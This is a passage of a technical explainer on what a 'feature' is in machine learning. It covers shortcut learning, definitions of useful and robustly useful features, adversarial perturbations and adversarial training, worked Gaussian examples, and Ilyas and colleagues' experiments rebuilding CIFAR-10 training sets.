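# Features as functions of the input: predictivity, feature learning and what a trained neural network uses

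## What "feature" means and why the definition matters

In machine learning, a feature is a property of an input, expressed as a number, that a model can use to predict something. Examples include how often a certain word occurs in an email and how furry the animal in a photograph is. Programmers once chose features by hand. A neural network learns its own features from raw pixels or text during training, so researchers have to find out afterwards which ones it uses.

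A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and other animals, and gets nearly all of them right, might be using the outline of the animal, the texture of the fur, or a faint pattern in the pixels that no person would notice. All three can predict the right answer on ordinary photographs, so testing the classifier on more of them won't show which it uses. Unusual photographs might. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hairless cat, which has a cat's shape but wrinkled skin more like an elephant's. A classifier that uses shape should classify it correctly, while one that uses texture may not. To test for the faint pattern, someone who knows the network's parameters can alter that pattern without visibly changing the picture and see whether the answer changes.

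### Inputs, labels and training

The cat sorter is a case of supervised learning. Each example pairs an input x, here a grid of pixel values, with a label y, the right answer. With two classes, we can write the label as +1 for a cat and −1 for anything else. The examples come from a data distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of photograph and label under some way of collecting photographs. People never have the distribution itself, only a dataset, which is a finite number of pairs drawn from it.

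A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function scores each answer, high for a confident mistake and low for a correct answer, and training lowers the average loss over the dataset. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how the loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The loss scores only the answers, not whether the classifier used ears or fur to reach them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) emphasizes that a tail is no more natural for a classifier to use than any other equally predictive property.

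A low training loss doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on new data. Suppose there are ten labelled photographs and ten thousand functions that answer +1 or −1 at random. Each function has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about ten of them will fit the dataset perfectly but do no better than chance on an eleventh photograph. Fitting accidents of the sample in this way is called overfitting. To detect it, practitioners hold back a test set, drawn from the same distribution as the training data but not used in training. A model that does well on the test set generalises, at least to new data of the same kind (called i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed).

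Such a test set cannot reveal that a regularity holds throughout the distribution but breaks outside it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger. At least three rules therefore work on both the training pictures and a test set made the same way: going by shape, counting white pixels, or going by location. A small network trained on these pictures had learned to go by location, so it did well on that test set but dropped to random guessing on pictures where location no longer predicted the shape.

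A feature like that, which works on new data of the same kind but fails on data that differ systematically, is a shortcut feature. The same article gives a more serious example, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on the hospital's pneumonia rate. The network in the toy case made no error by the standard of its training data. People classify stars and moons by shape, but the network could not have learned this from the pictures.

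One more piece of background concerns the inside of the network. It computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and typically passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are activations, and the layers between input and output are hidden layers. The last hidden layer is the representation layer, and what follows it is only a linear classifier:

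C(x) = sign(b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x))

Here fᵢ(x) is the i-th activation of the representation layer, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The network does all the complicated work before this sum, turning the photograph into a list of numbers, each computed from the whole image. The classifier then just adds up these numbers as weighted evidence for and against "cat".

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

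In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change that people could hardly see. They found the change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. They also reported that the same perturbation could fool a different network trained on a different part of the data. If these failures were accidents of one network's training, there would be little reason to expect a second network to share them.

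Two standard measures define what counts as a "small" perturbation. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny photographs with 3,072 colour values each, the usual limits are 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2, with values running from 0 to 1. The l∞ limit allows every value to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The l2 limit allows an adversary to change one value alone by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each. Robustness is always relative to a stated limit, because a feature might withstand one kind of change but not the other.

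*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such tiny changes matter. If every input value moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. The l∞ norm of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the sum rises by about 96 times the average weight size, while turning a single value from fully dark to fully bright changes the sum by only that value's weight. So even a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input is large enough. This calculation doesn't show whether the perturbed direction has anything to do with real cats. Ilyas and colleagues claimed, more boldly, that perturbations often work because they alter features that really do predict the label, on both training and test images.

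Adversarial training is the standard defence. It lowers the loss on the worst version of each image within the limit, instead of on the original image. In practice, this means first searching for a perturbation that raises the loss, then adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies the second step with Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst perturbed image gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss.

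Adversarially trained models tend to be less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered published results for 186 of them. The 98 trained to withstand attacks within the l∞ limit on CIFAR-10 averaged 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under attack. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a closely related architecture. Such a loss would be expected if adversarial training stops a network from using features that do predict the label, but the comparison can't rule out other causes. Fitting worst-case images is harder than fitting clean ones, and the ordinary models' figures come from published lists rather than from matched training runs.

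### Four things called a feature

Researchers use "feature" for at least four different objects, and it is easy to prove something about one and then assert it about another.

In traditional machine learning, a feature is an input variable, such as the age column in a table of patients or one pixel value in an image. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts this meaning with the one now common in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The traditional meaning survives in papers on adversarial examples. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), for example, describes attack strength "at every feature dimension", meaning at every value in the input. In this sense, a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features, all of them pixel values, and a property such as furriness is not a feature.

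Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a real number. A function that gives each photograph a furriness score is a feature, and so are the value of one pixel and each activation in the representation layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered this definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* and rejected it as too permissive. To them, "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, and a definition that admits every function does not distinguish them. They were also dissatisfied with "concepts that humans understand", since a network that predicts how proteins fold might discover a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. They worked with a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. The permissive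 definition is convenient for studying prediction, because one can take any function and measure how closely its values correlate with the label without looking inside a network.

Elhage and colleagues look for directions inside a network. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. On their account, the layer encodes a feature by moving that point along the feature's direction. When several features are present, their directions add up, each scaled by the strength of its feature. They stress that only this last step is linear, since the strength itself is almost certainly a nonlinear function of the input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the direction a "feature vector" and its strength in a given input a "feature activation".

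Every direction in a network's activation space gives a function of the input, which is how far the activations for that input extend along the direction. But a function of the input may have no corresponding direction, because a network need not set one aside for every property computable from a photograph. Even when a feature does have a direction, the activation along it may not equal the feature's strength, because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), and then the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, where two features share a single dimension and one pushes the activation up while the other pushes it down. If both features are usually absent, a ReLU recovers each of them almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance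 unexplained.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, attribute part of the confusion to people using "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation (the direction or neuron) and its content (what it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge). Philosophers of mind routinely distinguish the two. The word would still be ambiguous if people used it only for vehicles. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit as things that interpretability papers call features.

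Finally, in the theory of deep learning, a feature can be an eigenfunction of a kernel. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of several rival definitions. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. If you replace a function's value at each input with a similarity-weighted average of its values at all inputs, and the function changes only in scale, it is an eigenfunction of that kernel.

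The function sense is the broadest of the four, because input variables and eigenfunctions are functions of the input, and a direction defines one. So it makes sense to use "feature" for a function that returns one real number per input, and to call the other three by their own names.

### Predictive, learned, used

This definition splits the question about the cat classifier into three. Is the feature predictive in the data? Does training make a network learn it? Does the trained model use it? Most experiments on these questions study image classifiers or small synthetic tasks, and their results may not hold for other systems.

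Whether a feature is predictive depends on the function and the data distribution, not on any network. In the training pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, location predicts "star" perfectly, but it is useless for predicting "star" in the rearranged pictures. The function is the same and only the distribution has changed, so a feature is predictive only relative to a particular data distribution.

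Whether a network learns a feature also depends on the network. Shape, size and location distinguished the stars from the moons equally well, but the network learned location. Its layers were fully connected, so every unit had separate weights for every position in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position. It would have learned a different feature from the same data. Hermann and colleagues define a feature's "availability" as how easily a model can extract it from the input, and they find that a model can rely more on a sufficiently available feature than on a more predictive one.

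A real network has to construct its features before it can weight them. The simplified model in Ilyas and colleagues' paper does not cover which features a network will construct, because its classifier starts with a given set and only has to choose their weights. The loss falls in proportion to how well the weighted sum agrees with the label, so each step of gradient descent raises the weight of every feature that correlates positively with the label. Within that model, the classifier therefore uses every predictive feature.

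A network can contain a feature without using it. In the linear classifier, if the weight w₃ is zero, the activation f₃(x) may track furriness perfectly and still contribute nothing to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between all the information that an observer could decode from a representation and the part that later computations use. A network's behaviour can also mislead us about which features it uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed a standard network a cat with an elephant's skin, which it classified as "Indian elephant". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a preference in such a contrived conflict need not show what the network depends on in ordinary photographs.

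A network can represent a feature almost perfectly and make almost no use of it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) studies networks that predict how a physical system will evolve, and tests whether they use a conserved quantity, meaning one that stays constant as the system moves, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. An observer could read the quantity almost perfectly from a direction in a network's activations, but the network's predictions did not depend on it. When the training objective rewarded conserving the quantity, the predictions came to depend on that same direction.

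## Features as real-valued functions, and how predictivity is measured

To say that one feature is more predictive than another, we need a definition of a feature and a measure of predictivity. Papers from 2026 still use the ones Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019.

### The definitions

As before, the labels y are +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues count any real-valued function f of the input x as a feature. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) also require f to be measurable, which excludes functions too irregular to have an average. There are no other restrictions, so features include functions that no network could learn and no computer could evaluate.

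Ilyas and colleagues then shift and scale every feature so that

E[f(x)] = 0 and E[f(x)²] = 1,

where E stands for the average over the distribution. Scaling removes the choice of units, so a brightness score means the same whether it runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. The shift deals with unequal classes. If 70% of the photographs show cats, a function that returns 1 for every photograph agrees with the label on average, although it ignores the photograph. After the shift this function is zero everywhere, and no scaling can give it a variance of one, so constant functions drop out. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) puts the same condition on variance to a different use. It studies the robustness of functions without any labels, and without that condition a constant function would be perfectly robust.

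A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.

The feature's usefulness is the largest ρ that satisfies this, which is the average itself. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label and negative when it doesn't, and its magnitude is larger when the feature's value is further from zero. When the classes are equally common, the average is the correlation coefficient between feature and label. It can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if f(x) equals y on practically every input. We can require ρ to be positive without loss of generality, because if f is negatively correlated with the label, then −f is useful.

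Robust usefulness brings in an adversary who may replace x with x + δ, for any δ in a set Δ(x) of allowed perturbations. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[inf y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where inf is the lowest value that the adversary can reach with an allowed δ. The infimum stands inside the average because the adversary sees each input and its label before choosing δ. An adversary who had to pick one δ for all inputs couldn't hurt a linear feature at all when the classes are balanced, since the shift would help one class exactly as much as it hurt the other. The scaling still comes from the unperturbed data, so robust usefulness isn't a correlation and can fall below −1.

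Finally, a useful, non-robust feature has usefulness bounded away from zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Its robust usefulness is therefore negative, so the adversary can reverse the correlation, not just weaken it. This makes "robust" a fairly weak condition, since a feature whose usefulness drops from 0.9 to 0.05 under attack still meets it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) extends both thresholds to problems with many classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) keeps the idea of reversal without numerical thresholds, and defines a feature as non-robust if the perturbation makes it correlate with a different class.

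A classifier in this framework has the same form as the last layer of a network, with a weight w_f for each feature f and a constant b. In the simplest case, Ilyas and colleagues train it on the loss −E[y·(b + Σ w_f·f(x))]. This expands to −b·E[y] − Σ w_f·E[y·f(x)], so the loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness, E[y·f(x)], which makes correlation the natural scale here. But the loss is very crude. It has no minimum unless something limits the weights, and it ignores overlap between features. Ilyas and colleagues chose it for simplicity and note that the model extends to the losses used in practice, but under those losses a feature's usefulness alone no longer determines its weight.

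### Two features under attack

An example adapted from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, shows how these quantities can differ. Each input has 401 coordinates, and the two labels are equally common.

Feature A is a single coordinate that equals the label with probability 0.9 and minus the label otherwise. It already has mean zero and variance one, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

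The other 400 coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0.1y and variance 1. Each alone predicts the label only weakly, with a usefulness of about 0.1 and a sign that matches the label 54% of the time. Feature B is their sum, scaled to have a variance of one. For a given label, the sum has mean 40y and variance 400, so its average square is 40² + 400 = 2,000 and the scaling divides it by √2,000 ≈ 44.7. B's usefulness is therefore 40/44.7 = 0.894. Its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, because the sum's mean is two standard deviations from zero in the direction of the label. Adding coordinates helps because the mean of the sum grows in proportion to their number, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

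The adversary can move every coordinate by up to 0.2, which is a fifth of a standard deviation for the weak ones. It can push A's coordinate 0.2 away from the label, so A keeps a robust usefulness of 0.6. Against B, it moves all 400 weak coordinates at once, which shifts their sum by 80 and changes its mean from 40y to −40y. The weak coordinates then have the same distribution as they would for an input with the opposite label. B's robust usefulness is −0.894, and its sign matches the label only 2.3% of the time. So A is a robust feature and B is a useful, non-robust one, although B is the better predictor on clean data.

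The best possible classifier for this distribution uses both features and is right 98.8% of the time, but it can't also be robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if A's coordinate is right with probability p, any classifier that errs on a fraction e of clean inputs is right on at most a fraction e·p/(1 − p) of attacked inputs. With p = 0.9, this bound is nine times the clean error rate, so the best classifier is right on at most about 11% of attacked inputs.

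The proof depends on the inputs where A and the weak coordinates predict different labels. On clean data, A is wrong in about 83% of these cases, so a very accurate classifier must usually follow the weak coordinates. The adversary reverses the weak coordinates on inputs where A is right, which creates the same kind of disagreement. The classifier again usually follows the weak coordinates, which are now wrong. More training data wouldn't help, since the conflict is in the distribution. A classifier that uses only A is right 90% of the time with or without this attack.

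Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in a simple case with real data, training linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they used only the pixels that correlated relatively well with the label.

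The example also shows that robust usefulness depends, awkwardly, on what a function does with inputs that the distribution never produces. Suppose a second function returns the sign of A's coordinate instead of its value. The coordinate is always +1 or −1 in the data, so the two functions are identical there and both have a usefulness of 0.8. But when the adversary moves the coordinate from 1 to 0.8, its sign doesn't change, so the sign function has a robust usefulness of 0.8, while A's is 0.6.

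### Sensitivity of linear features

For linear features the cost of an attack has an exact formula, which Goh (2019) derived in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, a published comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the inputs have mean zero, and let a be a list of coefficients. The feature is

f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ,

where aᵀx is the weighted sum of the coordinates and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of that sum over the data. Dividing by it gives the feature a variance of one.

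Because f is linear, f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ), and so y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y·f(δ). The adversary only has to make y·f(δ) as low as possible, and the best value doesn't depend on x. Nor does it depend on y, since for every allowed δ the adversary may also use −δ. If the limit is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the lowest possible value of aᵀδ is −ε‖a‖*, where ‖a‖* is the dual norm, defined as the most that aᵀδ can reach with a δ of size 1. Averaging over the data gives

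robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖*/‖a‖_Σ.

Usefulness involves the label, while the sensitivity term involves only the inputs and the adversary's norm.

With a limit on each coordinate (the l∞ norm), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For A that sum is 1, so it loses 0.2·1/1 = 0.2. For B it is 400, so it loses 0.2·400/44.7 = 1.79 and falls to −0.894, as before.

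B is fragile against the previous adversary, but it is more robust than A when the limit is on the Euclidean length (the l2 norm) of δ. The dual norm is then the Euclidean length of a, which is 1 for A and about 0.45 for B. If δ may have a total length of 0.2, A still drops to 0.6, but B drops only by 0.09, to 0.805. Reversing B takes a perturbation longer than 2, compared with 0.8 for A.

In the l2 case, the sensitivity is one divided by the data's standard deviation along the direction a, so directions with little variation are fragile. Goh plotted usefulness against robustness for trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the data, which are directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The directions that carry fine detail were both less robust and less useful, and none of the plotted directions was both useful and non-robust, so Goh had to construct such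 features. Goh did this by adding up many fragile, individually weak directions, as in B, and also by contaminating a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one. The definition doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of feature.

The formula covers only linear features. For a smooth nonlinear feature and a small perturbation, the feature's gradient at x replaces a, so the sensitivity varies between inputs. A small perturbation may barely change a network's features on most photographs but change them a lot on a few, and robust usefulness averages over all the photographs.

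### Usefulness and sign accuracy

Hermann and colleagues measure predictivity differently, by the probability p that the feature's sign equals the label. For a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1, with balanced classes, the product y·f(x) is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so

ρ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Feature A is such a case, with p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8.

The synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues use Gaussian features instead. Given the label, the feature z has mean μy and variance 1. Its sign accuracy is p = Φ(μ), where Φ(μ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below μ. To produce data with a chosen accuracy they invert this and set μ = √2·erf⁻¹(2p − 1), where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. The usefulness follows after scaling z to variance one over both classes together:

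ρ = μ/√(1 + μ²), and therefore p = Φ(ρ/√(1 − ρ²)).

For feature B, μ is 2. The two kinds of feature have different usefulness at the same sign accuracy:

| Sign accuracy p | ρ if the feature is ±1 | ρ if the feature is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 54.0% | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 90.0% | 0.800 | 0.788 |
| 97.7% | 0.954 | 0.894 |

The two measures can rank features in opposite orders. A ±1 feature that is right 95% of the time has a usefulness of 0.90, slightly above B's 0.894, although B's sign is right more often. For features of other shapes, the gap can be much larger. For example, a feature could point towards the label with strength 1 on 99% of inputs and away from it with strength 99 on the remaining 1%. Its sign accuracy would be 99%, but its usefulness would be zero because the rare large errors cancel the many small correct values.

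The measures can also give different results for robustness. If the adversary may move each coordinate by 0.9, A's robust usefulness is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which makes A non-robust by definition. But a shift of 0.9 never moves A's coordinate across zero, so a classifier that uses only the sign of A is still right 90% of the time.

### What counts as a feature when every function does

Since any function is a feature, the output of the best possible classifier is one too. In the example with 401 coordinates, this feature has a usefulness of 0.976. Describing the classifier as having a single feature with weight 1 would be correct but would not explain how it works.

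The most useful feature is the average label given the input, E[y|x], shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. No other function of the input correlates better with the label. The maximal correlation of two random variables X and Y, as *An Information-theoretic Approach to Unsupervised Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Data* (2019) defines it, is the highest correlation between f(X) and g(Y) over all functions with mean zero and variance one. When Y is a label with two equally common values, g can only be the label itself or its negative, so the maximal correlation is the usefulness of the most useful feature. *Neural Feature Learning in Function Space* (2023) traces the idea to Hirschfeld in 1935 and notes that restricting f and g to linear functions gives canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method.

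The set of all functions also includes pure memorisation. For example, a function can store a list of training inputs with their labels and return the stored label for any input on the list. For any other input, it returns +1 or −1 depending on whether the hundredth decimal digit of some coordinate is even. Its usefulness is 1 on a balanced training sample but practically zero on the distribution, since a new input will almost never be on the list. A sample gives a good estimate of the usefulness of one function fixed in advance, typically within about 1/√n for n examples. But we can't use it to find the most useful of all functions, because some function always scores 1 on the sample.

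Some features are useful only in combination. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let the label be their product, y = x₁x₂. The usefulness of x₁ is E[x₁²x₂] = E[x₂] = 0, and the same holds for x₂. Any weighted sum of the two also has usefulness zero, but the product x₁x₂, which equals the label, has usefulness 1. Whether data contain a useful feature therefore depends on the class of functions allowed, which in this example must include products and not just linear functions.

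*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds this restriction into the measure. It opens with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory, the message can carry a lot of information about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a reader without that power learns almost nothing from it. The paper's measure, predictive V-information, is the information that x holds about y for someone limited to a family V of allowed predictors. It equals the lowest log loss that a member of V can achieve in predicting y without seeing x, minus the lowest that a member can achieve when it sees x. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer.

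If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is the amount of variance in y that a linear regression explains. In the coin-flip example, the inputs hold one bit of Shannon information about the label, but logistic regression on x₁ and x₂ can use none of it. If a hidden layer computes the product, logistic regression on that layer's output can use the full bit. Processing the inputs can add usable information, though never Shannon information, and this is arguably the purpose of a classifier's layers.

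Restricting the family also makes estimation possible. Xu and colleagues proved that the error of an estimate from n examples is at most the sum of two terms. One grows with the richness of V, measured by how well its members can fit random noise, and the other shrinks like 1/√n. The bound is uninformative when V contains all functions. Even linear functions are too rich for a small sample, because a linear function of 3,072 colour values can typically fit any labels on 3,000 photographs.

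In practice, researchers narrow the class of functions they count as features. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) counts only the outputs of neurons just before the final classifying layer. Ilyas and colleagues use the activations of a trained network's representation layer when they rebuild datasets. This makes the features measurable but ties them to a network, so which of them are useful depends partly on the data and partly on what that network computes.

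### Two Gaussians and two geometries

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for proofs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is Gaussian with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, so the two classes have the same shape and are centred at μ and −μ. Training fits the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, which gives the classifier sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ). When the coordinates are independent within each class, the weight on each is its entry in μ divided by its variance.

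In a two-coordinate example, the wide coordinate has mean y and variance 1, and the narrow one has mean 0.1y and variance 0.01. The class means lie one standard deviation from zero in both, so the two coordinates are equally useful (ρ = 0.707). The classifier's weights are 1 and 10, and it is right 92.1% of the time. By Goh's formula, an adversary with an l2 limit of 0.2 reduces the usefulness of the wide coordinate to 0.566 and that of the narrow one to −0.707. A step of about 0.2, almost entirely along the narrow coordinate, moves the mean of either class to the decision boundary, whereas a step along the wide coordinate alone would have to be 2.

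The classifier's weights reflect the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in units of the data's standard deviation, so a change of 0.2 is large along the narrow coordinate and small along the wide one. The adversary's limit is on Euclidean distance. Ilyas and colleagues call this difference a misalignment of two metrics, and their three theorems concern its size, how adversarial training affects it, and the direction of the classifier's gradient.

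**Vulnerability.** The first theorem gives the adversary a price instead of a limit. The adversary raises the loss as far as possible while paying C times the squared length of the perturbation. (The theorem as printed charges for the length itself, but the proof's formula belongs to the squared version.) The loss measures how improbable the input is under the fitted Gaussian for its label. If the data have variances σ₁, …, σ_d along their principal directions, the attack raises the loss, up to a constant factor, by

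Σ [(Cσᵢ/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − 1],

provided that Cσᵢ is greater than 1 in every direction. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, in other words when the data's geometry matches the adversary's. With C = 20 and a total variance of 2 over two directions, an even split gives 0.22, and a split into 1.9 and 0.1 gives 3.05.

This sum does not include the class means. A narrow direction therefore adds just as much to it when both classes have the same mean along that direction, even though the direction is then useless and, if the coordinates are independent, the classifier gives it no weight. The theorem measures how fragile the fitted density is, but usefulness has to come from the means, so Ilyas and colleagues' claim that the misalignment corresponds precisely to the existence of non-robust features is too strong for useful features. The Block Feature Model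 in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) lets usefulness and robustness vary separately by dividing the input into blocks, each with its own variance, sensitivity to attack and importance for the label.

**Adversarial training.** If training anticipates the attack, the second theorem shows that it still learns the true mean but inflates the variances. A variance σ becomes

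σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where λ falls as the adversary gets stronger. With no adversary, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns σ. The result holds for sufficiently weak adversaries, and the proof limits the average squared length of the perturbations rather than the length of each one, a difference that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows.

In the example with two coordinates, setting 1/λ to 0.01 corresponds to perturbations of length about 0.06. The wide coordinate's variance rises only from 1 to 1.02, while the narrow coordinate's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.026 and its weight falls from 10 to 3.8. Accuracy drops from 92.1% to 90.2%, and the average input is 0.35 from the boundary instead of 0.20. Adversarial training therefore still uses the narrow coordinate, but weights it as if it were noisier than it is.

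**Gradients.** The gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input is the weight vector, Σ⁻¹μ. In the example, the angle between this gradient and the line through the class means is 79 degrees after ordinary training and 70 after adversarial training. By the third theorem, the largest possible angle over all choices of means is smaller after adversarial training. In more than two dimensions, the theorem does not guarantee a smaller angle for a particular pair of means. Ilyas and colleagues connect this result with an observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people. The connection is suggestive, but photographs of cats and dogs do not follow two Gaussian distributions, and nobody has an equivalent of μ for them.

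Robustness reduces accuracy in both the Gaussian model and the example with 401 coordinates, but this isn't always the case. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust. Ordinary training on any standard loss still produces a fragile one, because it puts weight on a predictive but non-robust coordinate that could have been left out without losing accuracy.

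## Testing for non-robust features by rebuilding the training set

The Gaussian examples included useful, non-robust features by design. To find out whether photographs contain them too, Ilyas and colleagues altered the images in a training set, trained new networks on them in the ordinary way, and tested those networks on unaltered photographs. Suppose that only non-robust features predict the labels in the altered set. A network trained on it can then do well on unaltered photographs only if non-robust features predict the labels there too.

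They made four altered training sets from CIFAR-10 and repeated the work on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

### Copying a network's features into unrelated images

Nobody can list every function of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They treated the activations of its representation layer as the features it uses. They wanted a dataset in which these features are as useful as before and every other feature has a usefulness of zero. For each training photograph x with label y, the recipe is:

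1. Pick another training photograph at random, without regard to y.
2. Change its pixels by gradient descent until its activations in the representation layer are as close as possible to those of x. On CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps.
3. Store the altered image with the label y.

Suppose x shows a cat and the random photograph shows a ship. The starting photograph was chosen independently of the label, so whatever remains of the ship can't predict "cat", and only the features copied from x can. This is an approximation, because it assumes that the descent doesn't change any feature outside the representation layer. It also assumes that each activation in that layer is robust, but adversarial training makes the network's output robust without guaranteeing that each activation is.

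The result is the robust set. For the non-robust set, Ilyas and colleagues used the same recipe with an ordinarily trained network. Such a network may also use robust features, which the recipe does not exclude. But the altered images still looked more like the starting photograph than like x, so the descent had matched the activations without producing a recognisable cat. The labels of this set look random to a person.

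They then trained an ordinary classifier on each set and measured its accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs, with and without an attack. The limits on the attack apply to the l2 length of the perturbation.

| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
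| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data therefore gave an ordinarily trained network a good deal of robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. Overfitting explains part of the shortfall. Under attacks limited to 0.25, a network trained on the robust set kept 77.3% accuracy on its training images but only 62.5% on test photographs altered in the same way. The drop from there to 48% on unaltered test photographs comes from the difference between altered and unaltered images. Because a weak attack can make any network look robust, Ilyas and colleagues also tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a different attack loss. These lowered accuracy by no more than two points.

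Networks trained on the non-robust set had high accuracy and no robustness, although the set's labels look random. The results for both sets held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the activations, so the images were not simply encoding the first network's parameters. But the recipe doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, so it doesn't show that a perturbation small enough to be adversarial could carry the same information.

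### Relabelled adversarial examples

The other two sets have such a limit. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 and chose a target class t for each training photograph. They searched for a perturbation, with an l2 length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that made the network classify the photograph as t, and stored the perturbed photograph with the label t. In the random set, they drew t at random from all the classes. In the permuted set, t was always the next class in the list, so every cat got the label "deer".

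A perturbed image of a cat still looks like a cat, so almost all the labels in the random set and all the labels in the permuted set look wrong.

In the random set, the robust features should be almost useless. A small perturbation can't change them much, so they still indicate the original class, which is unrelated to the new label. The non-robust features should be useful, because the perturbation has moved them towards t.

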